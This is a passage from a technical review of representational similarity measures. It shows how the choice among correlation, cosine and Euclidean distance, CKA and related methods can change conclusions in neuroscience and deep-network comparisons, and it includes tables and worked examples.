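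Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* describes a study by Ramírez and colleagues in which the result depended on the distance measure. Single-view tuning explained more of the variance than mirror-symmetric tuning under correlation distance, but the two hypotheses were indistinguishable under Euclidean distance. Ramírez and colleagues concluded that the responses fit a code for head angle, but that aspects of mirror symmetry remain possible if the brain area's mean activity is part of the code.

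Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, re-analysed the scans of eight people from that experiment and found a full reversal rather than just a loss of significance. Their result may have been stronger because they used one pattern for each of the five views, whereas the 2014 matrix compared faces above the centre with faces below it. The table gives the average rank correlation between each region's RDM and the two hypothetical RDMs, with regions ordered from the earliest stage of processing to the latest.

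| Region | Correlation distance: single view / mirror | Euclidean distance: single view / mirror | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 0.54 / −0.30 | 0.47 / −0.27 | Same conclusion |
| Lateral occipital cortex | 0.42 / −0.14 | 0.33 / −0.07 | Same conclusion |
| Occipital face area | 0.21 / −0.21 | 0.15 / 0.01 | Difference loses significance |
| Fusiform face area | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.19 | Conclusion reverses |

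In the fusiform face area, single-view tuning fit the data significantly better than mirror symmetry with correlation distance (p = 0.013), but the result reversed with Euclidean distance (p = 0.018). The evidence is modest because five views give only ten dissimilarities per person, and neither result would remain significant after correction for all twelve comparisons (three ways of computing distance in each of four regions).

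Pattern length explains the reversal. Several studies have found that the face area responds more strongly to frontal faces than to profiles, so frontal faces produce longer patterns. Suppose the frontal pattern has length 3, and each profile pattern has length 1 and points 20 degrees to one side of it. Suppose also that each pattern has a mean of zero across units, so that correlation distance and cosine distance are equal.

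| Pair | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance after subtracting the mean pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile and the frontal view | 0.06 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| The two profiles | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The two profiles are farther apart by correlation distance than either is from the frontal view, as single-view tuning predicts. They are the closest pair by Euclidean distance, because their patterns have the same length and the frontal pattern is three times as long. Subtracting the mean pattern makes correlation distance depend on this difference in length, as it did in the 2017 simulations of tilted gratings. In the real face area, neither hypothesis did significantly better than the other after this subtraction.

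The conclusion for early visual cortex was the same under both distances because the lengths and directions of its patterns vary similarly with head angle. Each half of early visual cortex receives input mostly from one half of the visual field. Revsine and colleagues measured how brightness and contrast varied with head angle in photographs of 125 people from two face databases. In whole images, most of the variation (62% on average) was symmetric about the frontal view. In the left halves of the images, most of it (66%) was a steady rise or fall from one profile to the other. In a region that receives half of each image, pattern length would therefore also change steadily with head angle, so the two profiles would differ most in both length and direction.

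To test whether this is enough to produce the reversal, the team built an untrained eight-layer network with random connections. Its units average their inputs and have no built-in preferred view. The chance that a connection crosses between the left and right halves of the network rises from 2% after the first layer to 50% before the last. The team ran the network on both databases, with two image formats for each.

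In the last two layers, correlation distance favoured single-view tuning and Euclidean distance favoured mirror symmetry in all four combinations of database and format. The same activations therefore supported two rival theories of vision, although the network had no mechanism for recognising faces from different angles. Apparent mirror symmetry in an RDM is weak evidence for mirror-symmetric neurons if frontal faces also produce stronger responses.

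The choice of measure accounts for much of the disagreement between earlier studies, but not all of it. Axelrod and Yovel (2012) and Kietzmann and colleagues (2012) both subtracted the mean pattern in some form and reported mirror symmetry in the face area. Guntupalli and colleagues (2017) also reported it, but used plain correlation distance. Participants in that study could move their eyes freely, which may have affected the responses.

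### Twenty-seven representations of vowels

Nobody knows how the face area arranges faces, so there is no independent way to check either answer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, chose to study vowels because they have an external reference. A vowel's sound depends largely on two resonances of the vocal tract, the formants F1 and F2, which vary with the tongue's height and how far back it is. Standard signal processing recovers both formants from a recording. Each vowel therefore has a position in the F1–F2 plane, and the distances between vowels don't depend on the models being compared.

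They used recordings in 15 languages, each with between 5 and 28 vowel categories. For each of 27 representations, they averaged the patterns over all instances of each vowel, built an RDM of the vowels and computed its rank correlation with the RDM of formant positions. By default, they used cosine distance for the representations and Euclidean distance for the formants. The 27 representations are listed below by group, with each group's median score over the languages.

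| Representations | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.90 |
| Spectral features (fixed summaries of the energy at each frequency) | 3 | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs (networks that compress sound) | 4 | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 1 | 0.76 |
| Untrained copies of speech networks | 9 | 0.50 |
| A network trained on images, run at two frame rates | 2 | 0.33 |

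The claim under test is that pre-trained models recover the arrangement of vowels better than spectral features do. The medians differ by 0.047. Scores under different measures aren't on the same scale, so Khaous and Wisniewski express such gaps as a percentage of the interval between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. For RSA, the gap is 9.4%.

#### A test that changed its verdict

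Switching between cosine and Euclidean distance had its largest effect when Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA scores rise at the same rate as the number of vowel categories increases. They estimated the slope of each score against the number of categories and subtracted the CKA slope from the RSA slope. If the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, they concluded that the two methods behave differently. They repeated the test in five configurations, varying the number of dimensions they kept from each representation and whether they included small sets of vowels.

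| Dimensions kept | Number of categories | Euclidean: slope difference | Excludes zero? | Cosine: slope difference | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | −0.0004 | No | 0.0097 | Yes |
| 2 | 11 or more | 0.0013 | No | 0.0142 | Yes |
| 4 | All | 0.0013 | No | 0.0010 | No |
| 4 | 11 or more | 0.0083 | Yes | −0.0009 | No |
| 10 | 11 or more | −0.0049 | Yes | −0.0009 | No |

The conclusion changed in four of the five configurations, with two gaining significance and two losing it. Khaous and Wisniewski call these changes reversals, but none is a reversal in the sense used here, which requires clear differences of opposite sign. The changes are not just trivial threshold crossings, since the 95% intervals for the two distances don't overlap in any of the four, although in the last row they come within 0.0001 of each other.

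In the configuration in the top row, cosine distance raised the RSA slope from about 0.007 to about 0.017 because it divides by pattern length. With only two dimensions, this division reduces each vowel to a point on a circle, discarding its distance from the origin and therefore half of the information in its coordinates. The CKA slope was 0.0072 under both distances because CKA always uses inner products.

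#### The gap and the rankings

The switch also multiplied the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features by 1.77, which would take it from 0.047 to about 0.083. This increase comes from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance in the formant plane. Khaous and Wisniewski standardise both formants within each language, so the origin is near the middle of the vowel plane. Vowels at (0.2, 0.2) and (2, 2) are 2.5 apart by Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 0. Phoneticians usually measure vowel differences by Euclidean distance, so the larger gap isn't obviously the better estimate. The increase is also uncertain, because its 95% interval includes zero.

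Pre-trained models stayed ahead under both distances, so only the size of their lead changed. The ranking of all 27 representations also changed little, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two distances (95% interval 0.80 to 0.97). For the ranking of the 15 languages by their scores, the correlation was only 0.43 (interval −0.14 to 0.81).

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.93 means that about one pair of representations in nine changes order. A correlation of 0.43 means that about one pair of languages in three does, compared with half if the two rankings were unrelated. A claim that a speech model represents Thai vowels better than Turkish ones could therefore easily depend on the choice of distance. Discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds also changed the ranking of languages, but less (rank correlation 0.79).

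The 0.93 for representations may be inflated because it includes the untrained networks and the image network, which score so much lower than the rest that almost any measure would put them at the bottom. The effect of such controls can be seen in Khaous and Wisniewski's comparison of RSA with CKA and with Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit another and measures the remaining difference.

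| Methods compared | Rank correlation, all 27 representations | Rank correlation, 16 without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 |

By the same conversion, RSA and CKA order about one pair in thirteen differently when all 27 are included, and about one in six when the controls are left out. CKA ranked one codec and a model trained on music higher than RSA did, and a supervised speech model lower. The main claim, that pre-trained models beat spectral features, holds with all three methods. The margin is 9.4% of the interval with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes.

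#### Which vowels, rather than which measure

The choice of vowels could change the conclusion more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes and compared the speech model HuBERT with one set of spectral features. The average gap between the two was 0.054 to 0.059 at every size, but the gap varied widely among sets of the same size.

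| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

If the gaps are normally distributed, the spectral features would come out ahead in about 35% of sets of five vowels, 10% of sets of twelve and fewer than 1% of sets of twenty. Two researchers who each picked five vowels would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, about four times the 0.036 shift from changing the distance. Excluding sets that are more tightly or widely spread than real vowel inventories reduced the standard deviation of the gap for five-vowel sets by only about a fifth.

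The evidence that the choice of vowels matters more than the choice of distance is weaker for larger sets. With 14 vowels, the middle half of the random sets spans 10.7% of the interval, and the estimated effect of switching the distance is 7.2%. But the 95% interval for the switch runs from −5.4% to 16.5%, which contains the interval for the choice of vowels. The two intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty, since the one for vowels comes from random sets within English and the one for the switch comes from differences between languages.

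Small sets also limit how finely a rank correlation can distinguish models. The five Spanish vowel categories in this study give only ten dissimilarities, so the correlation can only change in steps of about 0.012, and four models had exactly the same score.

Grouping the inputs differently also changed the size of an effect. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores on average, by 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The gap between a strong speech model and its untrained copies fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Researchers make the same choice in an RSA of object categories when they decide whether to treat dogs as one category or each breed as its own.

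### Networks compared with brains

Benchmarks that rank networks by their similarity to the brain differ in more than the distance measure they use. Many use linear prediction instead of RSA. They fit weights that predict each voxel's response from a network's activations, then test the predictions on new inputs. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 47 vision models and fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. For RSA, they computed dissimilarity matrices with correlation distance and compared them by Pearson correlation.

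The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video without labels, had the highest overall scores with both linear prediction and RSA, but the two methods differed in how much room for improvement they showed. Höfling and colleagues compared each score with how well one person's brain matches another's. With linear prediction, the best models reached or exceeded this level in almost every brain region, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a better model from them. RSA scores showed no similar saturation.

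The most likely reason is the fitted weights. Linear prediction can downweight a dominant dimension that the brain region lacks, or amplify a weak one that it shares. RSA keeps each dimension's variance as it is in the network. A network can therefore contain everything needed to predict a voxel even if its dissimilarities between videos differ from the brain's.

Höfling and colleagues treated a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, and found several equivalent models for most regions. They cite Soni and colleagues (2024) and Ahlert and colleagues (2024) as finding that different alignment measures rank models inconsistently. Inconsistent rankings alone don't show that the measures support opposite conclusions, because the models that change order may be practically tied.

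A more surprising conclusion also held under both RSA and linear prediction. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained hundreds of image networks to sort the same photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes, and compared them with a network trained on the usual 1,000. In RSA with correlation distance and rank correlation, as few as eight classes were enough to match or exceed the 1,000-class network's agreement with late visual areas in people and monkeys. Linear prediction of individual voxels showed similar trends.

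That agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on how strongly each network expresses each feature, because linear prediction can change those strengths. It does not show whether Euclidean distance would give the same answer. The classes also mattered. When Mehta and Bonner derived them from raw pixel values, which mainly reflect brightness and contrast, agreement with the brain fell below that of an untrained network.

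Older comparisons of networks and brains are hard to combine because they used different distances. Grujičić reports that Cichy and colleagues (2016) used an angle-based distance, that Storrs and colleagues (2021) used Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and that Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) used both kinds. Storrs and colleagues found that networks with different architectures matched the visual system equally well and concluded that the networks had developed similar representations. If a study using correlation distance had found that one architecture matched better, the disagreement could have come from the choice of distance rather than from the networks.

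In 2024, correcting the bias in CKA removed one apparent match between networks and MEG recordings. The way CKA is calculated also affects what a network learns when CKA is part of the training objective. Murphy and colleagues point out that Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained networks to increase their CKA with neural recordings, which made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors).

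### Which layer matches best

Researchers often use RDMs to find the layer of one network that best matches a given layer of another network or a brain region. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues is the clearest case where the measure changed the answer, because the correct layer is known. The success rates imply that linear CKA and CCA chose different layers in at least 88.7% of cases, and that even reducing the bandwidth of Gaussian CKA from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the chosen layer in at least 18.7%.

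The choice of measure affected a conclusion about language models. Their late layers seemed to lose information about word meaning, but no longer seemed to once Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the units.

Khaous and Wisniewski found that rounding in the cosine distance can also affect the choice of layer. When two patterns point in almost the same direction, their cosine is just below 1. In single precision, the usual number format for network activations, numbers in that range are about 0.00000006 apart. Some of the smallest distances in the vowel study were around 0.000001, only about 17 such steps, so rounding could change their order.

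Recomputing the distances in double precision changed 698 of 5,985 scores by more than 0.00001. The largest change was from 0.794 to 0.891, about twice the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features. At the layers the study reported, no score changed by more than 0.0066, and the best layer changed for only one combination of model and language. The changes were mostly in untrained networks, the image network and the last layers of some trained models, whose patterns were nearly parallel. A large offset also makes a language model's patterns nearly parallel, so cosine RDMs of such models should be computed in double precision.

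How researchers choose a layer can matter more than which distance they use. If they pick the best layer, a network with 25 layers has 25 chances to match the vowels, while a set of spectral features has one. In the vowel study, choosing the best layer accounted for an estimated 46% of the pre-trained models' advantage.

On dSprites, a collection of simple generated shapes, the rule for choosing a layer changed which of two systems scored higher. When Khaous and Wisniewski chose the best layer of the image network ResNet-50 in each condition, its average RSA score was 0.731, compared with 0.693 for raw pixels. When they used the same relative depth for every network, ResNet-50 scored 0.605, below the pixels. They calculated the RSA score the same way both times.

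### How often conclusions reversed

The table counts the comparisons in which the measurement method changed. Four come from earlier sections: the ten image networks with different seeds, the apparent match with MEG, the late layers of language models, and the networks that compute easy and hard features. The table leaves out changes to the inputs or the choice of layer, and it counts each of the five RSA and CKA slope tests separately.

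| Outcome | Count | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 3 | View tuning in the fusiform face area; view tuning in late layers of the random network; best-matching layer under CKA and CCA |
| Clear under only one method | 8 | View tuning in the occipital face area; four slope tests; the match between networks and MEG; the loss of word meaning in late layers; saturation of the video benchmark |
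| Changed in size | 2 | Advantage of pre-trained speech models over spectral features, by distance; agreement between image networks with different seeds |
| Same conclusion | 7 | View tuning in early visual cortex and in lateral occipital cortex; one slope test; advantage of pre-trained speech models, by RSA, CKA and Procrustes; the leading video models; training on eight classes; the network with easy and hard features |

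These counts don't estimate how often a new study's conclusion would reverse, because some researchers looked for disagreement on purpose and several entries come from the same data. The total also combines different kinds of reversal. The face area is a brain region, the two-hemisphere network is untrained, and the test with trained networks replaced CKA with CCA rather than changing the distance between patterns. None of these three cases shows a conclusion about a trained deep network reversing only because a researcher switched between correlation, cosine and Euclidean distance.

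Such a reversal is quite possible in trained networks, because they can have the property that caused the reversal in the face area. Pattern length may vary with contrast, familiarity or word frequency while direction varies with content. In the vowel rankings, the order of some pairs also depends on the distance used, although Khaous and Wisniewski don't report which of those pairs differ reliably under both distances.

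A conclusion can hold under two different distances and still be wrong. For example, Euclidean and cosine distance both understated the similarity between networks that compute the same hard feature.

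## Grounds for preferring one measure to another

When a conclusion depends on the measure, a researcher needs a reason to trust one result over another. In a January 2024 article, Grujičić argues in five steps that neuroscientists who compare networks with brains do not yet have such a reason.

1. A network explains how a brain recognises objects only if the parts of the network responsible for this ability correspond to the parts of the brain responsible for it.
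2. Researchers take these parts to be representations, meaning patterns of activity that later stages use, and treat a match between RDMs as evidence that they correspond.
3. Correlation and Euclidean distance compare different properties of the patterns, so they match up different parts.
4. Researchers use both measures without establishing which properties matter for recognising objects.
5. A match between RDMs therefore leaves open which mechanism the network and the brain share.

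The main property in dispute is the overall strength of the response. Grujičić takes correlation distance to imply that later stages don't use strength to tell animate from inanimate objects, and Euclidean distance to imply that they do. Both inferences go too far. Correlation distance leaves strength out of the comparison, but the brain may still use it. Euclidean distance includes differences in direction as well as length, so a network can match a brain region under both measures. But the argument depends only on the weaker, correct claim that a match under correlation distance is no evidence about response strength.

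Step 4 describes current practice, which could change. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks with similar RDMs also make similar errors, especially on unusual images such as silhouettes. The best test would be to alter the activity of a neural population and observe the effect. Researchers have since tried something close to the error comparison. There are also other possible grounds for choosing a measure.

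### What a later layer can read out

One proposal is to count two layers as similar if later layers could extract the same information from them. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several common measures already do this for linear decoders.

Let X be a layer's activation matrix after subtracting the mean pattern. Let z be a list of n target values, one per input, such as 1 for every cat and −1 for every truck. A linear decoder multiplies the activations by weights w, which gives the output Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

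(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ [ (a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖² ]

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target. The constant a sets the cost of large outputs, and b sets the cost of large weights. A second layer Y has its own best weights v for the same target, and the inner product of the two outputs measures how well the decoders agree. If the targets are random, with variance 1 and no correlation between inputs, the average agreement is

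E[(Xw) · (Yv)] = Σᵢⱼ (K_X)ᵢⱼ (K_Y)ᵢⱼ, with K_X = X(aC + bI)⁻¹Xᵀ / n

where C is the covariance matrix of the units, and K_Y is the same expression for Y. If only large weights are costly (a = 0), K_X is the centred kernel matrix multiplied by a constant. Dividing by the size of the outputs then gives linear CKA:

CKA = E[(Xw) · (Yv)] / √( E‖Xw‖² · E‖Yv‖² )

Penalizing only large outputs (b = 0) makes the same ratio equal to the mean squared correlation from CCA. Penalizing large weights as well, as in ridge regression, gives the decoders used in another measure, GULP.

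Choosing between these measures therefore means deciding what to penalize in the later layer. A component with variance λ reaches the decoder's output with strength λ / (aλ + b). The table applies this formula to the earlier layer with one unit of variance 99 and 99 units of variance 1. The last column gives the score for two such layers that share only the unit of variance 99.

| What is costly | Strength of the dominant unit | Strength of each other unit | Score |
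|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights (CKA) | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Both equally (a = b = 1) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Large outputs (CCA) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A layer can't have arbitrarily large weights, which is a reason to prefer CKA to CCA. But training can give a later layer large weights on weak but useful directions, as it did in the small network that computed an easy and a hard feature. CKA would understate what such a layer reads out.

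The random targets are also unrealistic, because they assign unrelated values to two photographs of the same cat. Harvey and colleagues point out that a researcher can use a specific target instead. For a question about cats and trucks, a target that assigns 1 to cats and −1 to trucks is more relevant than the average over all possible targets.

This approach can also settle the choice between correlation and Euclidean distance in a network. If a decoder has a constant term and a penalty on its weights, its accuracy stays the same when we rotate the patterns or add the same pattern to all of them. Euclidean distance has the same invariances, but correlation distance doesn't. Euclidean distance therefore suits a layer whose output the next layer multiplies by fixed weights. If the next layer starts with LayerNorm, correlation distance is closer to what its weights receive. For brain regions,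 where the next operation is unknown, Grujičić's objection still applies.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that if the Procrustes distance between two layers is small, after suitable scaling, the average difference between decoders is small too. But decoders can also be similar when the distance is large. At the largest possible distance, √2 in their scaling, the average difference between decoders is 1.41 if the difference between the kernel matrices is concentrated in two dimensions, but only 0.2 if it is spread evenly over 100. A large Procrustes distance is therefore weak evidence that later layers could extract different things.

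### Sensitivity to changes in behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested measures against the accuracy of real classifiers. They wanted a measure to be sensitive only to changes that affect what a network can do. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the layer's activity they account for.

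They first compared copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds. The seventh layers of two copies were farther apart under PWCCA than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same copy. CKA and Procrustes distance did better. They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change was larger than the typical difference between seeds. By then, the accuracy of a classifier for film-review sentiment had fallen from its original 80%.

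| Measure | Components deleted | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so by the time CKA registered the change, more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing had gone.

For the main test, the team took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between the other representations' distances from the reference and their differences from it in accuracy. The table gives results for language models.

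| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

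Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but none of the three worked well in the last two rows. The third row also undermines the initial assumption that differences between seeds don't matter. The networks in that row performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, ran a test much like the one Grujičić had suggested. They compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets, including silhouettes and pictures with altered textures. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, usually on the penultimate layer, and recorded its decisions. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar layers also behaved similarly, for example by failing on the same images.

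| Measure | Average correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA with correlation distance | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

These results favour measures that preserve the overall geometry of a layer. They don't show whether correlation or Euclidean distance is better, because RSA and CKA also differed in how they compared the matrices. Bo and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation for RSA, whereas CKA takes the cosine between the centred matrices.

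The high correlations may also come largely from coarse differences, since the set included untrained versions of four networks. Bo and colleagues used d′, the gap between two averages in units of their spread, to assess how well each measure separated groups of networks. For trained and untrained networks, d′ was 3.73 with Procrustes distance, but 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with linear prediction. Behaviour also separated these groups well, so a measure could correlate highly with behaviour just by distinguishing trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences.

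When networks differ only in their random seed, the relation is much weaker. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten such networks and correlated their similarity with their differences in accuracy. A positive value means that networks with more similar representations also tended to have closer accuracies. For the image network ResNet18, the correlation was 0.36 with CKA and 0.06 with RSA. For BERT on film reviews, it was −0.06 with CKA and −0.23 with RSA.

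### Agreement with confusions

Another way to choose a measure is to compare it with the errors a classifier makes. If a classifier often confuses the responses to a bicycle and a motorcycle, a good measure should place those responses close together. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues applied this test to two fMRI studies. In one, 20 people sorted 16 geometric shapes into categories. In the other, 14 people judged the sizes of objects in 54 natural images.

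For every pair of stimuli, the team trained a linear classifier to tell the two brain responses apart. They calculated the rank correlation between the classifiers' accuracies and each measure's distances. The table compares each measure with Pearson correlation in 12 visual regions. The values are z statistics, and positive ones mean a better fit than Pearson.

| Measure | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
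|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 12.1 | −5.2 |
| Cosine | 4.5 | −22.8 |
| Mahalanobis, variances only | 8.8 | −7.6 |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | −3.2 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis, shrunken covariance | no significant difference | 11.3 |

At least one measure beat Pearson correlation in each study, but most of the measures that beat it in one study did worse than it in the other. Within each study, the pattern of results was almost the same in every region, with average correlations between regions of 0.95 and 0.96. The average correlation between the two studies was −0.27.

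Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the way the brain computes similarity may change with the task or stimuli. The two studies' results may also differ because of the amount of data. The study of natural images had 16 scanner runs per person and the study of shapes had six, which matters most for Mahalanobis distance. But the amount of data wouldn't explain why Euclidean distance did better than Pearson correlation in one study and worse in the other.

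The classifier may also favour measures that resemble its own calculations. To check for this, the team tested whether each measure placed an object closer to one of the same shape than to one of a different shape. Across 14 measures, success correlated at 0.63 with fit to the confusions among natural images, and at −0.81 with fit to those among geometric shapes. The ranking of measures therefore carried over to a new task with the same images, but not to the study that used geometric shapes.

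Confusions are less informative for a deep network. Without noise, a classifier may separate nearly every pair of inputs, leaving few confusions to compare. The network's own errors are available at its output, but they depend on all the later layers as well as the one under study.

### Recovering a known answer

A researcher can also test measures on networks whose differences are known. Klabunde and colleagues did this with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. In one test, they added a "shortcut" to the training data, an artificial feature that indicated a label. This label was always correct for one group of networks, random for another, and correct for a fixed share of examples in the remaining groups. They then gave all the networks test data with random shortcuts. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

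In other tests, the groups differed in how many training labels were random or in how heavily the team had altered the training inputs. The table gives results for ResNet18 on photographs and BERT on film reviews. A score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. The two Procrustes columns differ only in whether each layer's activation matrix was scaled to a standard size.

| Known difference | Network | CKA | RSA | Procrustes, scaled | Procrustes, unscaled |
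|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Random labels | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random labels | BERT | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Altered inputs | ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Altered inputs | BERT | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The fourth row shows how much scaling alone can matter. Procrustes distance did far better without it at recognising which BERT models had learned random labels, so the overall size of the activations must differ between the groups of models. For altered inputs, scaling helped. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and 11th for networks that process graphs, and no measure did well throughout. Khandaita and Gerken, who used the same benchmark in 2026, likewise call the performance of similarity measures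 "very task-dependent".

Testing a measure on a known difference between networks is useful only if that difference resembles the one under study. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) judges measures partly by how well they separate networks with different architectures. Bo and colleagues found that the soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual units, did this best (d′ of 1.61). But architecture hardly affected how the networks behaved, since no behavioural comparison separated the architectures with a d′ above 0.61. A measure that separates architectures well may therefore be a poor guide to differences in behaviour.

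Outside references, such as the vowel formants that Khaous and Wisniewski used, avoid this problem, but few subjects have them. Reliability can't replace a known answer, because a measure can give consistent results that reflect something irrelevant.

### Same behaviour, different geometry

Behavioural tests assume that what a network does constrains how its layers arrange the inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that it need not. They analysed networks with two sets of weights and no nonlinear operations. An input x produces the hidden pattern h = W₁x and the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is the same as before, because

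W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

but the hidden pattern is now Qh.

Suppose three inputs produce the hidden patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third is a Euclidean distance of 1 from each of the others. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the patterns become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The third is still 1 away from the first but is now 10 away from the second, although the network's outputs have not changed.

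Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom by making the hidden patterns of one network form the shape of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network a new function without affecting its hidden patterns.

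A measure that rates such networks as dissimilar describes their geometry correctly but would do badly in a behavioural test. Ignoring Q doesn't solve the problem, since CCA ignores it and agreed least with behaviour in the study of image networks.

Ordinary training may restore some of the connection. Braun and colleagues prove that the hidden similarity matrix depends only on the training data if the network is as robust as possible to noise in its weights. Such a network minimises

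‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't have this effect. The digit network started from small weights, and before the team changed it, its hidden patterns did reflect the task. But minimising the total size of the weights instead gives a different similarity matrix for the same function. Two networks trained with different penalties can therefore have different RDMs even if they behave identically.

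A high similarity score is more informative than a low one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that two representations almost always supported similar accuracy as their representational similarity approached 1, but often did so when it was low too. This result concerns what a given family of decoders could extract, so it doesn't contradict the proof that two networks can use the same hidden patterns differently.

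### A worked procedure: category or texture?

Suppose a researcher asks whether a layer of an image network encodes category or texture. A classifier could probably recover both, so the researcher compares how much each influences the distances between images. Ordinary photographs can't separate the two influences, because cats are furry and trucks are metallic. Grujičić cites evidence that networks often rely on texture and people on shape, yet the RDMs of the two can still match, because objects with similar textures often have similar shapes. The researcher therefore needs images that combine every category with every texture, such as cats and trucks rendered in both fur and metal.

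The next decision is which differences between activation patterns should count. For example, fur may make the whole layer more active. If the next layer uses fixed weights, this increase is a way of encoding texture, which favours Euclidean distance. This is less true if the next layer normalises each pattern first, which favours cosine or correlation distance. When a few units dominate the distances, standardising each unit may be justified, but only if the next layer doesn't rely on the high variance of those units.

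Before calculating any distances, the researcher should inspect the pattern lengths, the mean pattern and the variance of each principal component. Consider a layer with two units:

| Image | Pattern | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cat | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| Metal truck | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Fur cat | (6, 3) | 6.71 |
| Fur truck | (3, 6) | 6.71 |

The fur patterns are three times as long as the metal ones, so dividing by length will matter. The mean pattern is (3, 3), far from the origin, so subtracting it will change the cosine distances. The principal components have variances of 4.5 and 2.5, and the first separates fur from metal.

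The researcher then changes one operation at a time. The table compares the average distance between images that differ only in category with the average distance between images that differ only in texture.

| Measure | Only category differs | Only texture differs | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2.83 | 4.47 | Texture |
| Euclidean, units standardised | 1.51 | 2.39 | Texture |
| Euclidean, across-unit mean subtracted | 2.83 | 1.41 | Category |
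| Cosine | 0.20 | 0 | Category |
| Correlation | 2.00 | 0 | Category |
| Cosine, mean pattern subtracted | 0.60 | 1.45 | Texture |

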